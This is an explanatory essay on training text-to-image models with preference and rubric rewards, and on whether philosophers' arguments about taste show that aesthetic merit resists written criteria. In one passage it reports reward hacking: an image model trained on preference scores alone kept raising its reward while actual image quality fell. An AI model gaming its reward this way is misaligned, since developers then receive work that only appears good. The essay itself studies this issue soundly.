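# Explicit criteria for aesthetic and creative quality in model training

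## What would it mean to specify aesthetic quality for a model?

A text-to-image model produces an image from a written description, called the prompt. Developers first train the model on a very large collection of captioned images. The collection contains both dull and good pictures, so a model that imitates it produces both. Developers therefore commonly add a second stage, in which they give the model's images a score, called the reward, and adjust the model to produce more images like those that score well.

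The difficulty is deciding what should earn a high reward. For spelling, a program can compare the letters in the image with those in the prompt. For beauty, developers mostly either fit a score to people's choices between images or write a list of criteria, called a rubric, and have a second model check each image against it. Rubrics are based on the assumption that words can convey to someone what makes an image good, even if that person does not already see it. Philosophers have disputed this assumption since the eighteenth century.

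### Training with a reward

In each round of reward training, the model produces several images for each prompt, a scoring procedure gives each image a reward, and the training algorithm changes the model's parameters to make images like the higher-scoring ones more probable. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) ran 150 rounds with 48 prompts per round and 24 images per prompt, so each update of the model used 1,152 images.

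Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, give the usual objective:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,c)\right] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(p_{\theta}\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

Here *c* is a prompt, *x* is an image the model produced for it, and *r(x,c)* is the reward. The first term is the average reward, which training pushes up, and the second is a penalty. *p*<sub>θ</sub> is the model in training, and *p*<sub>ref</sub> is the reference model, which is the same model before reward training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two differ in the images they tend to produce, and β sets the weight of the penalty. When β is zero, training only maximizes the reward, while a large β keeps the model nearly unchanged. The penalty helps preserve what the model had already learned that the reward leaves out.

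A reward is also useful without any training. A developer can generate a batch of images for one prompt, score them all and keep the best.

### Preference pairs and scalar reward models

Few people could say whether a poster deserves 6.5 or 7 out of 10, and fewer would give it the same score a week later. Choosing between two posters is easier and usually more reliable. Developers therefore collect preference pairs, each consisting of two images for the same prompt and a record of which one a person preferred. *ImageReward* (2023), an early model trained on such pairs, used 136,892 comparisons over 8,878 prompts. Ban and colleagues had about 5 million votes from Arena, a website where visitors compare the outputs of competing models.

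To turn choices into scores, developers generally use a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every image has a hidden score and that the gap between two scores fixes how often people prefer one image to the other. A survey, *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), states it in a form that suits hand calculation:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{\,r(A)}}{e^{\,r(A)} + e^{\,r(B)}}$$

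Suppose poster A has a score of 2 and poster B has a score of 1. Then *e*² is about 7.39 and *e*¹ is about 2.72, so the probability that a person prefers A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or roughly 0.73. If the scores were equal, the probability would be 0.5.

Fitting runs this calculation backwards, starting from the recorded votes and finding scores that make them likely. Each vote adds a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. In the example, the penalty is about 0.31 for a vote for A and 1.31 for a vote for B, so repeated votes for B would bring the two scores closer together and eventually reverse their order. A neural network trained this way on many thousands of pairs can score images that nobody has voted on.

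Only the gap between scores matters, so posters with scores of 12 and 11 would give the same 0.73. For this reason, the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a reward model as a proxy built from comparisons and warns against reading its raw score as an absolute measure. The 0.73 could also mean either that everyone leans mildly towards A or that a quarter of the public can't stand it.

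The result is a scalar reward model, which takes an image and a prompt and returns a single number. In *AutoRubric-T2I*, Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026) place ImageReward, PickScore and the HPS (Human Preference Score) series in this class, and object that a single number does not show which aspects of the image produced it.

Votes also mix visual appeal with faithfulness to the prompt. Two images for one prompt usually differ in several ways at once, and a person may choose the prettier one or the one that shows what the prompt asked for. Su and colleagues found that training on votes made HPSv3, a scalar model, better at predicting what people like but worse at judging what an image shows. HPSv3 predicted people's choices about 10 percentage points better than the general vision-language model its developers had built it on. But its accuracy was 16.6 points lower on a test of matching an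 image to the right one of two captions, where the captions name the same things in different arrangements.

### Why developers want rubrics

A rubric lists such considerations separately. *RubricRM* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a rubric as stating what to evaluate, how much each aspect matters and what each score level means. A judge model that can read both text and images applies the criteria, and a formula combines the results into one reward. In *RubricRL*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2025) had a judge model apply ten yes-or-no criteria for each prompt. They believed their work was the first to use rubric rewards to train text-to-image models.

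Explicit criteria appeal to developers because they offer control. Cameron R. Wolfe explains in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that preference votes capture a developer's standards only in aggregate, across a large amount of data, so nobody can locate a particular standard. Suppose a model starts putting a glowing sunset in the background of every concert poster. With a scalar reward model, the developer sees high scores and has to guess the cause. A rubric lets the developer check which criteria the sunset posters met, delete or reweight a criterion, add one about unrequested scenery, and train again without collecting new votes. Feng and colleagues argue for rubrics on the grounds that developers can inspect, extend and adjust them.

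An audit of this kind can reveal only a limited amount, because how open a rubric is depends on what its lines are about. Someone who reads the line "the colours work well together" still can't tell which colour schemes the judge model will pass.

### Three kinds of criteria for one poster

Take the prompt "a poster for a jazz concert by the Blue Lantern Trio on 14 March, with a trumpet player". A rubric for it might contain these lines:

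| Kind | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Prompt faithfulness | The date reads "14 March" and is spelled correctly. A trumpet player appears. |
| Craft | All the text is legible. The player's hands have the right number of fingers. Flat areas of colour show no banding. |
| Aesthetic merit | The composition has energy. The colours work well together. The lettering suits the music. |

Prompt faithfulness is whether the image shows what the prompt asked for. Someone who hates jazz or has no interest in posters can still check whether a jazz poster shows the requested date, and so can a machine. For one of the models they trained, Ban and colleagues had a judge model transcribe all the visible text without seeing the prompt, then compared the transcript with the words the prompt requested.

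Craft covers competent execution. *AtelierEval* (2026), a benchmark for people and models that write image prompts, treats freedom from visible flaws as technical soundness, independent of stylistic or aesthetic preference. This separation mostly holds, but a designer may smear the lettering of a jazz poster on purpose, in which case the illegible text is not simply a defect. *DesignTaste* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that compares generated designs with award-winning ones, instructs its judge model to distinguish deliberate roughness from unintended error, which requires some sense of what the designer intended.

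With aesthetic merit, the basic requirement itself is hard to state. A criterion that says to look for energy in a composition doesn't help a person who can't already see it, because recognizing energy takes the taste that the rubric was supposed to spell out. A standard is codifiable if someone could apply it correctly without already having the relevant taste. The date criterion meets that test and legibility nearly does, but "the composition has energy" does not, at least as it stands.

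Plainer words don't reliably capture an aesthetic quality such as energy. Suppose a developer defines a composition as having energy if strong diagonals cross it, the figure stands off centre and the colours contrast sharply. Plenty of lifeless posters fit that description, while a picture of a lone trumpeter in the centre of a flat background may be full of energy without fitting it. *Mage-Flow* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a captioning model instructions that rule out words like "beautiful" and ask for concrete descriptions of colour, light, shadow and composition. This works for captions, which only have to describe an image, but a criterion is needed to judge the image, and a neutral description doesn't provide that judgement.

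Rubrics in use are much the same. The instructions for the aesthetic judge in *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) begin with a checklist of technical defects, such as blown-out highlights, visible steps in what should be a smooth gradient, and waxy skin. The criteria for artistic merit include whether the framing is "pleasing" and whether the colours "work well together", and the top score goes to images of "gallery quality". *EfficientPosterGen* (2026) uses a five-point scale on which a poster with three points lacks a "wow" factor and one with four is eye-catching. *PosterCraft* (2025) has an exact rule for text, under which a poster with a single wrong character cannot win if there is a flawless alternative. From the posters that pass, the judge must pick the one with the "highest possible aesthetic value", guided only by a list of aspects to consider,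 such as composition, palette and typography.

Some developers therefore use rubrics for prompt faithfulness but not for aesthetics. For Tencent's image model, described in *WeLM-Image* (2026), a rubric supplies the faithfulness reward and a model trained to compare pairs of images supplies the aesthetic reward. Ban and colleagues likewise use rubrics for faithfulness, unwanted additions and known faults, and a scalar model for general visual appeal. *SenseNova-U1.5* (2026) states that hand-crafted objectives have trouble with aesthetic quality because it reflects composition, fidelity, style and wider human preference all at once. Feng and colleagues, however, include aesthetics in their rubric criteria.

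A criterion can still be useful if it contains a taste word such as "energy". Judge models have learned from a vast amount of human writing, much of it about pictures, and may apply the word much as people do. In that case, the taste is in the judge model, and the written criterion does little more than invoke it. Whether that counts as specifying aesthetic quality depends on what "specify" means.

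### Three senses of "specify"

Criteria may define quality, in the sense that being good consists in meeting them. The date on a poster can be judged this way, because it is correct if the right characters appear in the right order. A definition of aesthetic merit would have to hold without exception. One dull poster that met every criterion would refute it, and so would one splendid poster that did not. Chen and colleagues point out that a poster for a single music festival could be built on photography, abstract graphics or typography, and that checking for the requested content cannot determine which design works better. A definition would have to admit all of these approaches and still separate good posters from bad within each.

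Criteria may instead predict people's judgments. Such criteria can have exceptions, and a researcher can measure how well they predict by checking how often they pick the image that people picked, on pairs not used to fit them. For comparison, Su and colleagues tested scalar reward models on the ImageReward test pairs and measured accuracies from 61.6 percent for PickScore to 66.8 percent for HPSv3, where guessing would give 50. No method can reach perfect accuracy, because people disagree about some of the pairs. A criterion can also predict well while having nothing to do with quality. If skilled designers happened to save their work in larger files, for example, file size would predict votes.

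Criteria may also serve as a training target. They must then still track quality after a model has been trained to satisfy them, which is a harder test than prediction because training changes the images. Strong diagonals may go along with energy in posters that people made for other reasons. But a model rewarded for diagonals will put them everywhere, and the old correlation is then a poor guide to the new posters. When Ban and colleagues trained an image model on preference scores alone, the reward kept climbing while the actual quality of the images soon levelled off and then fell. This happened with their own reward model, even though it was based on millions of votes, and with PickScore. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure.

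The senses are connected, but not tightly. A true definition of quality would be a safe target if the judge model applied it correctly, because any image that met the criteria would be good. Criteria that only predict quality don't guarantee this. But a target can work without being a definition. It only has to be accurate for the images that training reaches, and the penalty for drifting from the reference model keeps that range narrow. A rubric for jazz posters could therefore work well in training without defining what makes a jazz poster good.

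They also require different evidence. A single counterexample can refute a definition, and votes on new pairs can test a prediction. Testing a target requires training a model on the criteria and then asking people about the images it makes. Ban and colleagues did this by entering their trained models in Arena's blind comparisons, though the reward had been trained on earlier votes from the same site.

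## Why have philosophers denied that taste follows rules?

Four philosophers, one from the eighteenth century and three from the twentieth, argued that no set of written rules, however long or careful, could capture a quality such as a poster's energy. They did not all deny the same thing, and some of their arguments are much stronger objections to a rubric than others.

### Pleasure and proof

A judgement such as "this poem is beautiful" has two features that are hard to reconcile. Kant holds in *The Critique of Judgement* (1790) that it rests on a pleasure the speaker feels. But the speaker also claims to be right and demands that everyone else agree, even if the speaker knows that most people won't. Mere liking involves no such claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* (2003) illustrates the difference with Kant's example of Canary wine. A person who enjoys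 the wine doesn't think that someone who dislikes it is mistaken, whereas an admirer of Shakespeare's sonnets does think so of a reader who gets nothing from them.

To prove that others must agree, the admirer would need a rule that every poem of a certain kind is beautiful. If this poem were of that kind, it would follow that it is beautiful, and anyone who accepted the premises would have to accept the conclusion, even without reading the poem. But no argument can make a person enjoy a poem, and for Kant a judgement of taste has to rest on that enjoyment. The admirer can therefore ask for everyone's agreement but can't compel it by argument.

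In section 32 Kant describes a young poet who is convinced that his poem is beautiful, and neither the public nor his friends can persuade him otherwise. He may outwardly give way to them because he wants applause, but he still thinks the poem is good. Years later, when practice has sharpened his judgement, he drops his early opinion of his own accord. His critics may have been right from the start, but he couldn't adopt their verdict until he could see the fault for himself.

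Kant then imagines a poet who reads him a poem he dislikes and tries to prove it beautiful by citing the rules of Batteux and Lessing, two well-known critics of the time. Kant says he would sooner believe that the rules are false, or don't apply to this case, than let them decide his verdict.

The argument shows only that an opinion reached by rule is not a judgement of taste in Kant's sense, not that the opinion is mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that people often form opinions about beauty without feeling the pleasure, by trusting an expert or reasoning from similar cases. Such opinions can be true, just as someone with a blocked nose can tell from the date on the carton that the milk has gone off. Kant also allows that someone who has found one tulip after another beautiful may conclude that all tulips are. He classes that conclusion as a logical judgement based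 on judgements of taste.

The demand for agreement is open to doubt as well. Florian Cova and Nicolas Pain (2012) asked people about correctness in a questionnaire, and used the answers to challenge the idea that people claim to be correct when they judge beauty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that people describe their own practice badly, and that professed sceptics still judge music and household objects as if some judgements were better than others. That seems right about the practice, but it doesn't show that the practice is justified. Kant justified the demand by arguing that all human beings share the mental faculties whose interplay produces pleasure in beauty, which the same entry finds not particularly plausible. If the demand has no basis, disagreements about beauty are like disagreements about wine, and a rubric can be right or wrong only about what people like.

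### What a critic's reasons are for

If nobody can prove that a picture is good, it is puzzling that critics give reasons at all. Arnold Isenberg took up this puzzle in the essay "Critical Communication" (1949). Avci (2022), in *On the Defensibility of Aesthetic Judgments*, sets out the account of criticism that Isenberg rejected, on which a critic offers an argument with three parts:

- a verdict: this picture is good;
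- a reason: it has a certain quality;
- a norm: any work with that quality is, to that extent, good.

The verdict doesn't follow from the reason without the norm, and Isenberg objects that critics neither have nor need such norms. His example is a passage by the art historian Ludwig Goldscheider on El Greco's painting *The Burial of Count Orgaz*, in which two saints hold the dead count in front of a row of mourners. Goldscheider compares the outline of the foreground figures to a wave. It rises and falls steeply around a grey monk on the left, bends inwards around the saints, and rises and falls steeply again around a priest on the right. As an argument, this would require a norm that wavelike outlines make pictures better. But anyone could draw a hundred such lines on a blackboard in a few minutes, as Isenberg points out, and nobody would admire them.

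Isenberg concludes that Goldscheider is telling readers how to look. A reader follows the outline across the canvas, sees figures that had seemed separate as one group, and notices a quality that the word "wave" only roughly indicated. The reader gets the rest of the word's meaning from the painting. Critics can also name something the reader has already half noticed. In another of Isenberg's cases, which Avci retells, a critic lists a book's piled-up clauses and repetitious diction, and a reader recognizes the monotony he had felt but not identified. Isenberg calls the aim of such criticism "sameness of vision", which may or may not be followed by agreement on the verdict.

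This is a persuasive description of good criticism, but Isenberg went further and wrote that critics never make a purely descriptive statement that would leave a person willing to predict, before seeing a work, that he will like it more. Sibley (1959), in *Aesthetic Concepts*, called this highly questionable. It looks false, because a person who has enjoyed nearly every painting of a rough sea has good grounds to expect to enjoy the next one.

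Isenberg's account also makes it hard to distinguish a good reason from one that merely gets a viewer to notice something. A false story about El Greco's life would meet his standard for a reason if it happened to make a visitor notice the wave. Avci separately objects that Isenberg never makes clear how perceiving a picture completes the meaning of a critic's words.

### Pale colours and the word "delicate"

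Isenberg wrote about whether a work is good, and Sibley about more specific words, such as "graceful", "balanced", "garish" and "delicate". Sibley calls a word an aesthetic term when applying it takes taste, by which he means an ability to notice things, not a set of likes and dislikes. A person with normal eyesight and intelligence can see that a painting is mostly blue and green and has kneeling figures in the foreground, but may fail to see that it is serene.

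Sibley accepts that aesthetic qualities depend on such plain, non-aesthetic features, so that a vase is delicate because of its particular colours and curves. What he denies is that any list of plain features is ever enough to establish that an aesthetic term applies. Other words help to show how unusual this would be:

| Word | Features that count | What one can conclude from a full description |
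|---|---|---|
| Square | Four equal sides and four right angles | The figure is square. |
| Intelligent | An open list, such as mastering facts or solving chess problems | The person is intelligent, once the description includes enough of them. |
| Contract | Offer and acceptance, unless there was fraud, duress or lunacy | There is a contract, if no such exception is present. |
| Delicate | Pale colour, slimness and gentle curves, but only typically | The object is very possibly delicate. |

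Sibley grants that plain features can rule an aesthetic term out. If a catalogue says that a painting has only pale colours, thin lines and gentle curves, with nothing heavy or angular, a reader who has not seen it can conclude that it is not garish. Someone who thought it might be would not have understood the word. The same features also count in favour of "delicate", though only typically. It is natural to call a thing delicate because of its pale colouring, but odd to call it delicate because of its bright colouring.

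But the reader still can't conclude that the painting is delicate. Pale colours, thin lines and gentle curves are just as typical of paintings that are insipid, anaemic or washed out. The painting may also have no particular character at all.

This claim is stronger than saying that the rule for "delicate" has exceptions. Legal rules have exceptions too, and the list of them may never be complete. Yet a lawyer who knows that there was an offer and an acceptance, and that nothing voided them, knows that there is a contract. "Delicate" doesn't work this way. Under a rule that pale, slim and gently curving things are delicate unless they are also angular, heavy or bright, the insipid painting would count as delicate, because it has none of those three disqualifying features. It fails to be delicate only because it is insipid, and it takes taste to see that.

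Sibley argues that nobody could state the conditions for a quality such as delicacy, even with a sample of every shade and curve to make up for missing words, because the same colour that makes one picture delicate can spoil another.

Sibley still grants that someone without taste could do quite well by following rules. Such a person might study many examples, work out some generalizations, and frequently call the right things delicate. But he would be guessing, and a slight change in an object could make his generalizations fail at any time. He would also have no more reason of his own to choose delicate things than a deaf man has to avoid noisy places. Sibley objects that this person has no idea what delicacy is, but sets no limit on how often the guesses could be right.

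People learn what delicacy is from examples, with someone to point things out. A critic may draw attention to some flecks of colour, name the quality, compare the light to that of a summer evening in Norfolk, or ask how much less effective the picture would have been with a lighter yellow. If none of this works, the critic repeats it all with gestures. Sibley adds that parents and teachers introduce children to aesthetic words in much the same way. He and Isenberg largely agree that a critic's talk succeeds when the other person sees the quality.

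### Do all aesthetic terms lack conditions?

Peter Kivy objected that some aesthetic terms do have conditions. "Unified", which is on Sibley's own list, is a good test case when applied to music. If an analyst shows that every theme in a symphony develops from the same four notes, and that the finale brings back the opening, it is hard to see how a listener could still deny that the symphony is unified.

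Sibley could reply that "unified" sometimes means no more than "built from a few themes", just as he observes that "delicate", said of glassware, sometimes means no more than "thin". In the sense that requires taste, a symphony built from four notes can still lack unity. But this reply works against every counterexample. If a word stops being an aesthetic term whenever someone finds a rule for it, the thesis is true by definition and is no longer a claim about the words people actually use.

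In *Why Aesthetic Value Judgements Cannot Be Justified*, Kulka examines Eddy Zemach's objections, which start from complete descriptions. Someone could write out a painting as a list of number triples, with two numbers for each position and one for its colour, much like a digital image file. The list fixes how the painting looks, and therefore whether it is delicate. Sibley wrote that people may describe a thing "as fully as we please" without settling whether it is delicate, and Kulka concedes that this was wrong. But a complete list describes only one picture and its exact copies, and it provides no rule for judging a different one.

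Zemach also argued that partial descriptions provide partial evidence. For example, people who hear what happens in a film guess, often correctly, that it is dramatic. Kulka replies that if someone twisted the line of the *Mona Lisa*'s mouth and made her cross-eyed, more than 99 percent of the number triples describing the painting would stay the same, but its air of mystery would be gone. This shows that even a nearly complete description can leave out the part that matters. Partial descriptions can still be useful evidence, though, because evidence doesn't have to be right about every picture.

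Kulka (*Estetika*, 2009) concludes that the thesis fails as Sibley stated it but holds for words of praise. It fails for descriptive words because someone who has never seen Notre-Dame can infer that it is Gothic from a mention of its pointed arches, ribbed vault and flying buttresses. It also fails for some words of blame, since a play is boring if the actors repeat its first three minutes unchanged for two hours. But Kulka thinks nobody can state sufficient conditions for "beautiful" or "exquisitely balanced", because any incomplete description picks out at most a style, and every style can include bad works.

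He adds that if such conditions existed, someone could publish them as a cookery book for masterpieces, and no such book exists. This second argument is incomplete, because a test for recognizing good paintings isn't yet a method for making them. Reward training reduces the difference between the two, since it uses a test for good images to produce more images that pass. A rubric that captured "exquisitely balanced" would therefore come close to being such a cookery book.

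Kulka extends the argument to comparisons. He considers two bullfighting prints that Picasso made in 1959, using the same technique and at the same size. Each print balances different elements, so there seems to be no common basis for calling one better balanced than the other. He calls this conclusion scandalous and offers it as a challenge to other theorists, because he believes that aesthetic judgements can be justified. The conclusion would be a problem for preference pairs, which rely on people making such comparisons. But it is doubtful that different means make results incomparable, since one bridge can carry more traffic than another with a quite different structure.

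### Truth without laws

Mary Mothersill held in *Beauty Restored* (1984) that some judgements of taste are true even though there are no laws of taste. A law of taste would state that anything with certain features is beautiful, so someone could apply it to an object nobody had yet seen.

Mothersill's account of beauty makes the theses compatible. She holds that a thing is beautiful if it is disposed to please people because of its aesthetic properties. She uses "aesthetic property" to mean a property so specific that only things nobody could tell apart share it. The properties that make a melody pleasing therefore belong only to that melody. "This melody is beautiful" can be true because of how the melody sounds, without implying anything about other melodies. Many ordinary causal claims are similar. A person can know that one remark ended a friendship without knowing any law about remarks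 of that kind.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy agrees with Mothersill that correct judgements don't need laws behind them, but disagrees about why there are no laws. Mothersill held that nothing more fundamental explains their absence, while the entry attributes it to Kant's first point, that judgements of taste rest on feeling. It argues that judgements based on feeling and judgements about physical features are subject to such different constraints that laws are unlikely to connect them. This argument needs more support, because pain is also a feeling and it follows heat and pressure fairly reliably.

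A weakness of Mothersill's position is that part of the lawlessness comes from her choice of terms. Her properties are so specific that they could not appear in a useful law whatever people were like. A researcher who wanted generalizations would look at coarser features, such as symmetry or contrast, and her account does not rule out that these tend to go with beauty.

### Consequences for a written rubric

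If any one of these arguments is sound, a rubric can't define aesthetic merit. A developer can still justify criteria for an image's faults more easily than criteria for its merits, because Sibley allows that plain features can rule an aesthetic term out, and Kulka allows that they can sometimes establish a fault. Sibley's thesis doesn't apply to a criterion such as "the lettering is graceful", which already contains an aesthetic term, but it does imply that the developer can't replace "graceful" with a list of plain features that guarantees grace. In 1959 Sibley set aside the separate question of whether qualities such as grace or balance count in general towards a work's merit. He later answered it with a qualified yes, which is closer to Monroe Beardsley's view that there are general standards.

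Isenberg's argument applies most directly to the scoring. A formula that adds points for each criterion treats each one as the kind of norm he rejected, under which any image with that quality is better to that extent. A criterion about the outline of the figures could instead direct a judge model to examine that outline before it scores the whole image.

These philosophers' views still allow some prediction of taste. Kant accepts the generalization about tulips, Sibley's man without taste is often right, and Mothersill denies that there are laws, which leaves room for tendencies with exceptions. A criterion that picks the preferred image in 60 percent of new pairs has some predictive value and is compatible with all three views.

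Two claims would count against predicting aesthetic judgments. Isenberg claimed that no description gives anyone grounds to expect to like a work more. Kulka reads Sibley as claiming that plain features might not even raise the probability that an aesthetic term applies. That reading goes beyond the text. Sibley wrote that pale colours typically count towards delicacy, and in the reprint that Kulka quotes, he denies only that such features are "logically sufficient". Experiments can test both claims. If people call pale pictures delicate more often than bright ones, the second claim is false.

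Even a rubric that predicted every vote would not refute Kant's point about correctness. If people who call something beautiful are claiming to be right, the majority can be wrong, and the rubric could still score the worse image higher.

Training a model to use pale colours, thin lines and gentle curves would not teach it to make a picture delicate rather than insipid.

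## Can there be general criteria of artistic merit all the same?

Critics praise many works for the same few qualities, such as unity in a sonata, wit in a comedy or grace in a dancer, and readers rarely ask why these count as merits. *Of Primary Features in Aesthetics* (Tsu, 2018) describes a heated debate between generalists, who think general principles lie behind such praise, and particularists, who think none do.

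A generalist can accept Sibley's 1959 thesis that no list of plain features guarantees an aesthetic quality such as delicacy. The generalist may be claiming only that such qualities count toward a work's merit.

### The key in the cask

In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), David Hume defended rules of art as observations about "what has been universally found to please in all countries and in all ages", not as principles anyone could deduce. His main test is whether a work keeps pleasing people over time. Influence or prejudice can make a bad poet fashionable for a while, but Homer pleased readers in Athens and Rome, and people in Paris and London still admired him two thousand years later.

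These rules come from experience, so experience can also correct them. Critics complained that the Italian poet Ariosto mixed the comic with the serious and kept interrupting his own stories. Hume thought readers enjoyed Ariosto despite these faults. But he added that if the supposed faults were what pleased readers, they would not be faults, and the critics' rule would be wrong.

Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote* to explain what rules are for. Sancho Panza boasts that good judgement in wine runs in his family. Two of his kinsmen once tasted wine from a cask with an excellent reputation. Both thought it good, except that one found a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughed at them. Then someone emptied the cask and found an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

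The kinsmen would have been right even if no one had emptied the cask, but they could not have proved it to the people who laughed. Hume thinks a rule of art provides the same kind of proof. Suppose a critic sees nothing wrong with a slightly overblown passage in a poem. An opponent can show him grossly overblown passages that he already dislikes, and get him to accept a rule against overblown writing. The opponent then shows that the disputed passage has a little of the same fault. The critic has to conclude that his taste was too coarse to notice it.

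This comparison is incomplete because the key proved that there was iron and leather in the wine, but not that a trace of either made it worse. For that, Hume relies on what pleases or displeases people "when presented singly and in a high degree". But people who would hate a mouthful of salt still want some in their soup. Most works of art are mixtures of qualities, so the effect of a quality by itself is weak evidence of its effect in a work.

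Hume ultimately defines the standard of taste as the joint verdict of true judges, people who combine good sense and delicate feeling with practice, wide comparison and freedom from prejudice. He admits that such people are rare and hard to identify, but insists that whether someone has these traits is a question of fact. This helps to avoid the circularity of defining good works as those that good judges like and good judges as those who like good works. For example, a tester could check whether a critic notices small changes to a picture without first deciding whether the picture is good. Prejudice is harder to test for, and only measurement can show how far qualified judges agree.

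Hume doesn't expect complete agreement even from good judges. A reader's favourite may be Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty, and no standard can decide between these preferences, because none of them is a mistake. A developer who followed Hume would collect good judges' verdicts for each kind of audience, and would use written rules mainly to persuade people who doubted those verdicts.

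### Unity, complexity and intensity

The American philosopher Monroe Beardsley thought that three criteria hold without exception: unity, complexity and the intensity of regional qualities (Jovanović 2015, *Consistency, Conversational Implicatures and the Generality of Critical Reasons*). A regional quality belongs to a whole but not to its parts, like the gloom of a painting in which no single brushstroke is gloomy. Beardsley holds that a work always gets better if it gains in one of the three and loses nothing in the other two. Other qualities affect a work's merit through these three, so the same quality can help one work and harm another.

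Wit in a tragedy is a good test of Beardsley's principle. Just after the king's murder in *Macbeth*, a drunken porter jokes while someone knocks at the castle gate. The jokes can increase the tension, because the audience is waiting for someone to find the body. Similar jokes would ruin the end of *King Lear*, when Lear comes in carrying his dead daughter. The principle still holds, because intensity counts in favour of both scenes, even though jokes make the first more intense and would make the second less so.

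But the principle may be too easy to defend against counterexamples. If a painter lined up all the figures in a picture of a riot, the picture would become more unified and probably worse. A defender of Beardsley can answer that the picture must have lost intensity. Unless someone can measure intensity without judging how good the picture is, no example could count against the principle.

The entry on aesthetic judgment in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a different objection, based on a distinction between three layers, which are plain features, qualities such as intensity, and merit. Beardsley may have found laws that connect intensity with merit, but there are still no laws about which plain features make a thing intense. A developer could therefore use "the poster is intense" as a criterion with Beardsley's endorsement and still have no instructions for applying it.

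### Merits that context can reverse

Sibley took a more cautious position in "General Criteria and Reasons in Aesthetics" (1983). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of the Aesthetic* (2009) explains that he regarded some qualities, such as grace, balance and comicality, as inherently positive. It makes sense to say simply that a play is good because it is comical, but saying that it is good because it lasts twelve minutes or contains many puns requires further explanation. Yet comical elements can make a particular work worse. Jovanović adds that for Sibley the same is true of Beardsley's three criteria, because a work's qualities affect one another in mostly unpredictable ways.

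What remains general is then hard to see. Jovanović, drawing on Oliver Conolly and Bashshar Haydar, suggests that a critic can praise a play for its wit without explaining further, but a critic who blames the play for its wit has to explain how the wit did harm, perhaps by interrupting the audience's grief. On this reading, wit is presumed to be a merit unless a critic shows otherwise. Jovanović doubts that the praise is ever quite complete, since a listener can always ask for further explanation.

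Bergqvist (2010), in *Why Sibley is Not a Generalist After All*, argues that this position is not generalism. Jovanović replies that Sibley explicitly rejected the view that any reason for praising one work could equally be a reason for faulting another. Either way, the position gives a developer only a presumption in favour of certain qualities, without listing the circumstances that overturn it.

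The presumption may come from the history of the words. John Bender proposes that qualities such as tragic force count as merits because they have so often appeared in outstanding works, and Jovanović combines this proposal with Sibley's view. The words for these qualities have come to imply praise, though a speaker can cancel the implication. This account is plausible, and a model could learn such an association from text, but it doesn't explain why wit improves *Macbeth* and would ruin the end of *King Lear*.

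In *Evaluating Art* (1988), George Dickie looked for something that stays fixed while the effects vary. Shelley (2002), in *The character and role of principles in the evaluation of art*, takes Dickie's principles to state that certain qualities are always merits in isolation from a work's other qualities. On that view, jokes at Lear's entrance would still have a merit, but the rest of the scene would outweigh or destroy it. Jovanović objects that hardly any work could have only one quality that bears on its value. Isolation is an especially odd condition for wit, because a remark's wit depends partly on its timing and occasion. Shelley argues that Dickie is wrong about what principles are and wrong that critics infer merit from them. Even a true principle of this kind would leave open whether a joke improves the scene it is in, and Hume's story about the wine has the same gap.

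### Why these principles give no overall score

A common way to compute a rubric reward is to multiply the result for each criterion by a weight and add up the products. This assumes that a criterion is worth the same number of points in every work. The following invented ratings, for four plays that differ only in the listed qualities and their effects on each other, show the difficulty:

| Play | Witty? | Tragic? | Judges' rating out of 10 |
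|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | 2 |
| B | Yes | No | 5 |
| C | No | Yes | 7 |
| D | Yes | Yes | 4 |

Wit seems to raise the score by three points when we compare plays A and B but lower it by three when we compare C and D, so no single weight fits both pairs. If a developer took the weights from A, B and C, the formula would give D a score of 2 + 3 + 5 = 10, although the judges gave it 4.

The developer could subtract six points from any play that is both witty and tragic. That would fit the table but also penalize *Macbeth*, where the jokes help. To fix this, the developer would need another criterion for how the jokes affect the scene. A rubric with ten yes-or-no criteria has 45 pairs that might interact in this way and 1,024 possible combinations of answers. Sibley's presumption in favour of wit doesn't determine the number of points for any of them.

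Beardsley's criteria always count in a work's favor, but they have no weights. His principle ranks one poster above another only if it is at least as good in all three respects and better in one, so it can't rank a more unified poster against a more complex one. If the three qualities vary independently and there are no ties, each poster in a pair has a 1/8 chance of winning on all three, so the principle ranks only a quarter of all pairs. The real share is probably smaller, because adding complexity often makes unity harder to achieve. A developer can fit weights to people's votes, but those weights describe how the voters balance unity against complexity on average and don't follow from Beardsley's principle.

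Other generalists defend weaker principles. Stephen Davies limits each one to a type of work, such as Hollywood Westerns or romantic symphonies, and Bender says only that works with a certain quality tend to be better for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Davies gives no reason to think the exceptions disappear within a type. Bender's principle allows for exceptions, but the entry argues that it doesn't match the way critics talk, since we would suspect that a critic who called a painting "almost certainly good" hadn't seen it.

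That objection doesn't undermine a rubric, since a developer can work with probabilities. The entry also argues that a principle drawn from observations can be no more reliable than the observations themselves. That holds for errors the observations share, but random errors partly cancel out in an average. A generalization from the verdicts of a thousand attentive viewers could therefore reasonably correct one tired viewer's verdict.

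### A category before the criteria

Davies's proposal requires a critic to know what type of work she is judging. Kendall Walton argued in "Categories of Art" (1970) that the type she takes it to be affects which aesthetic qualities she sees in it.

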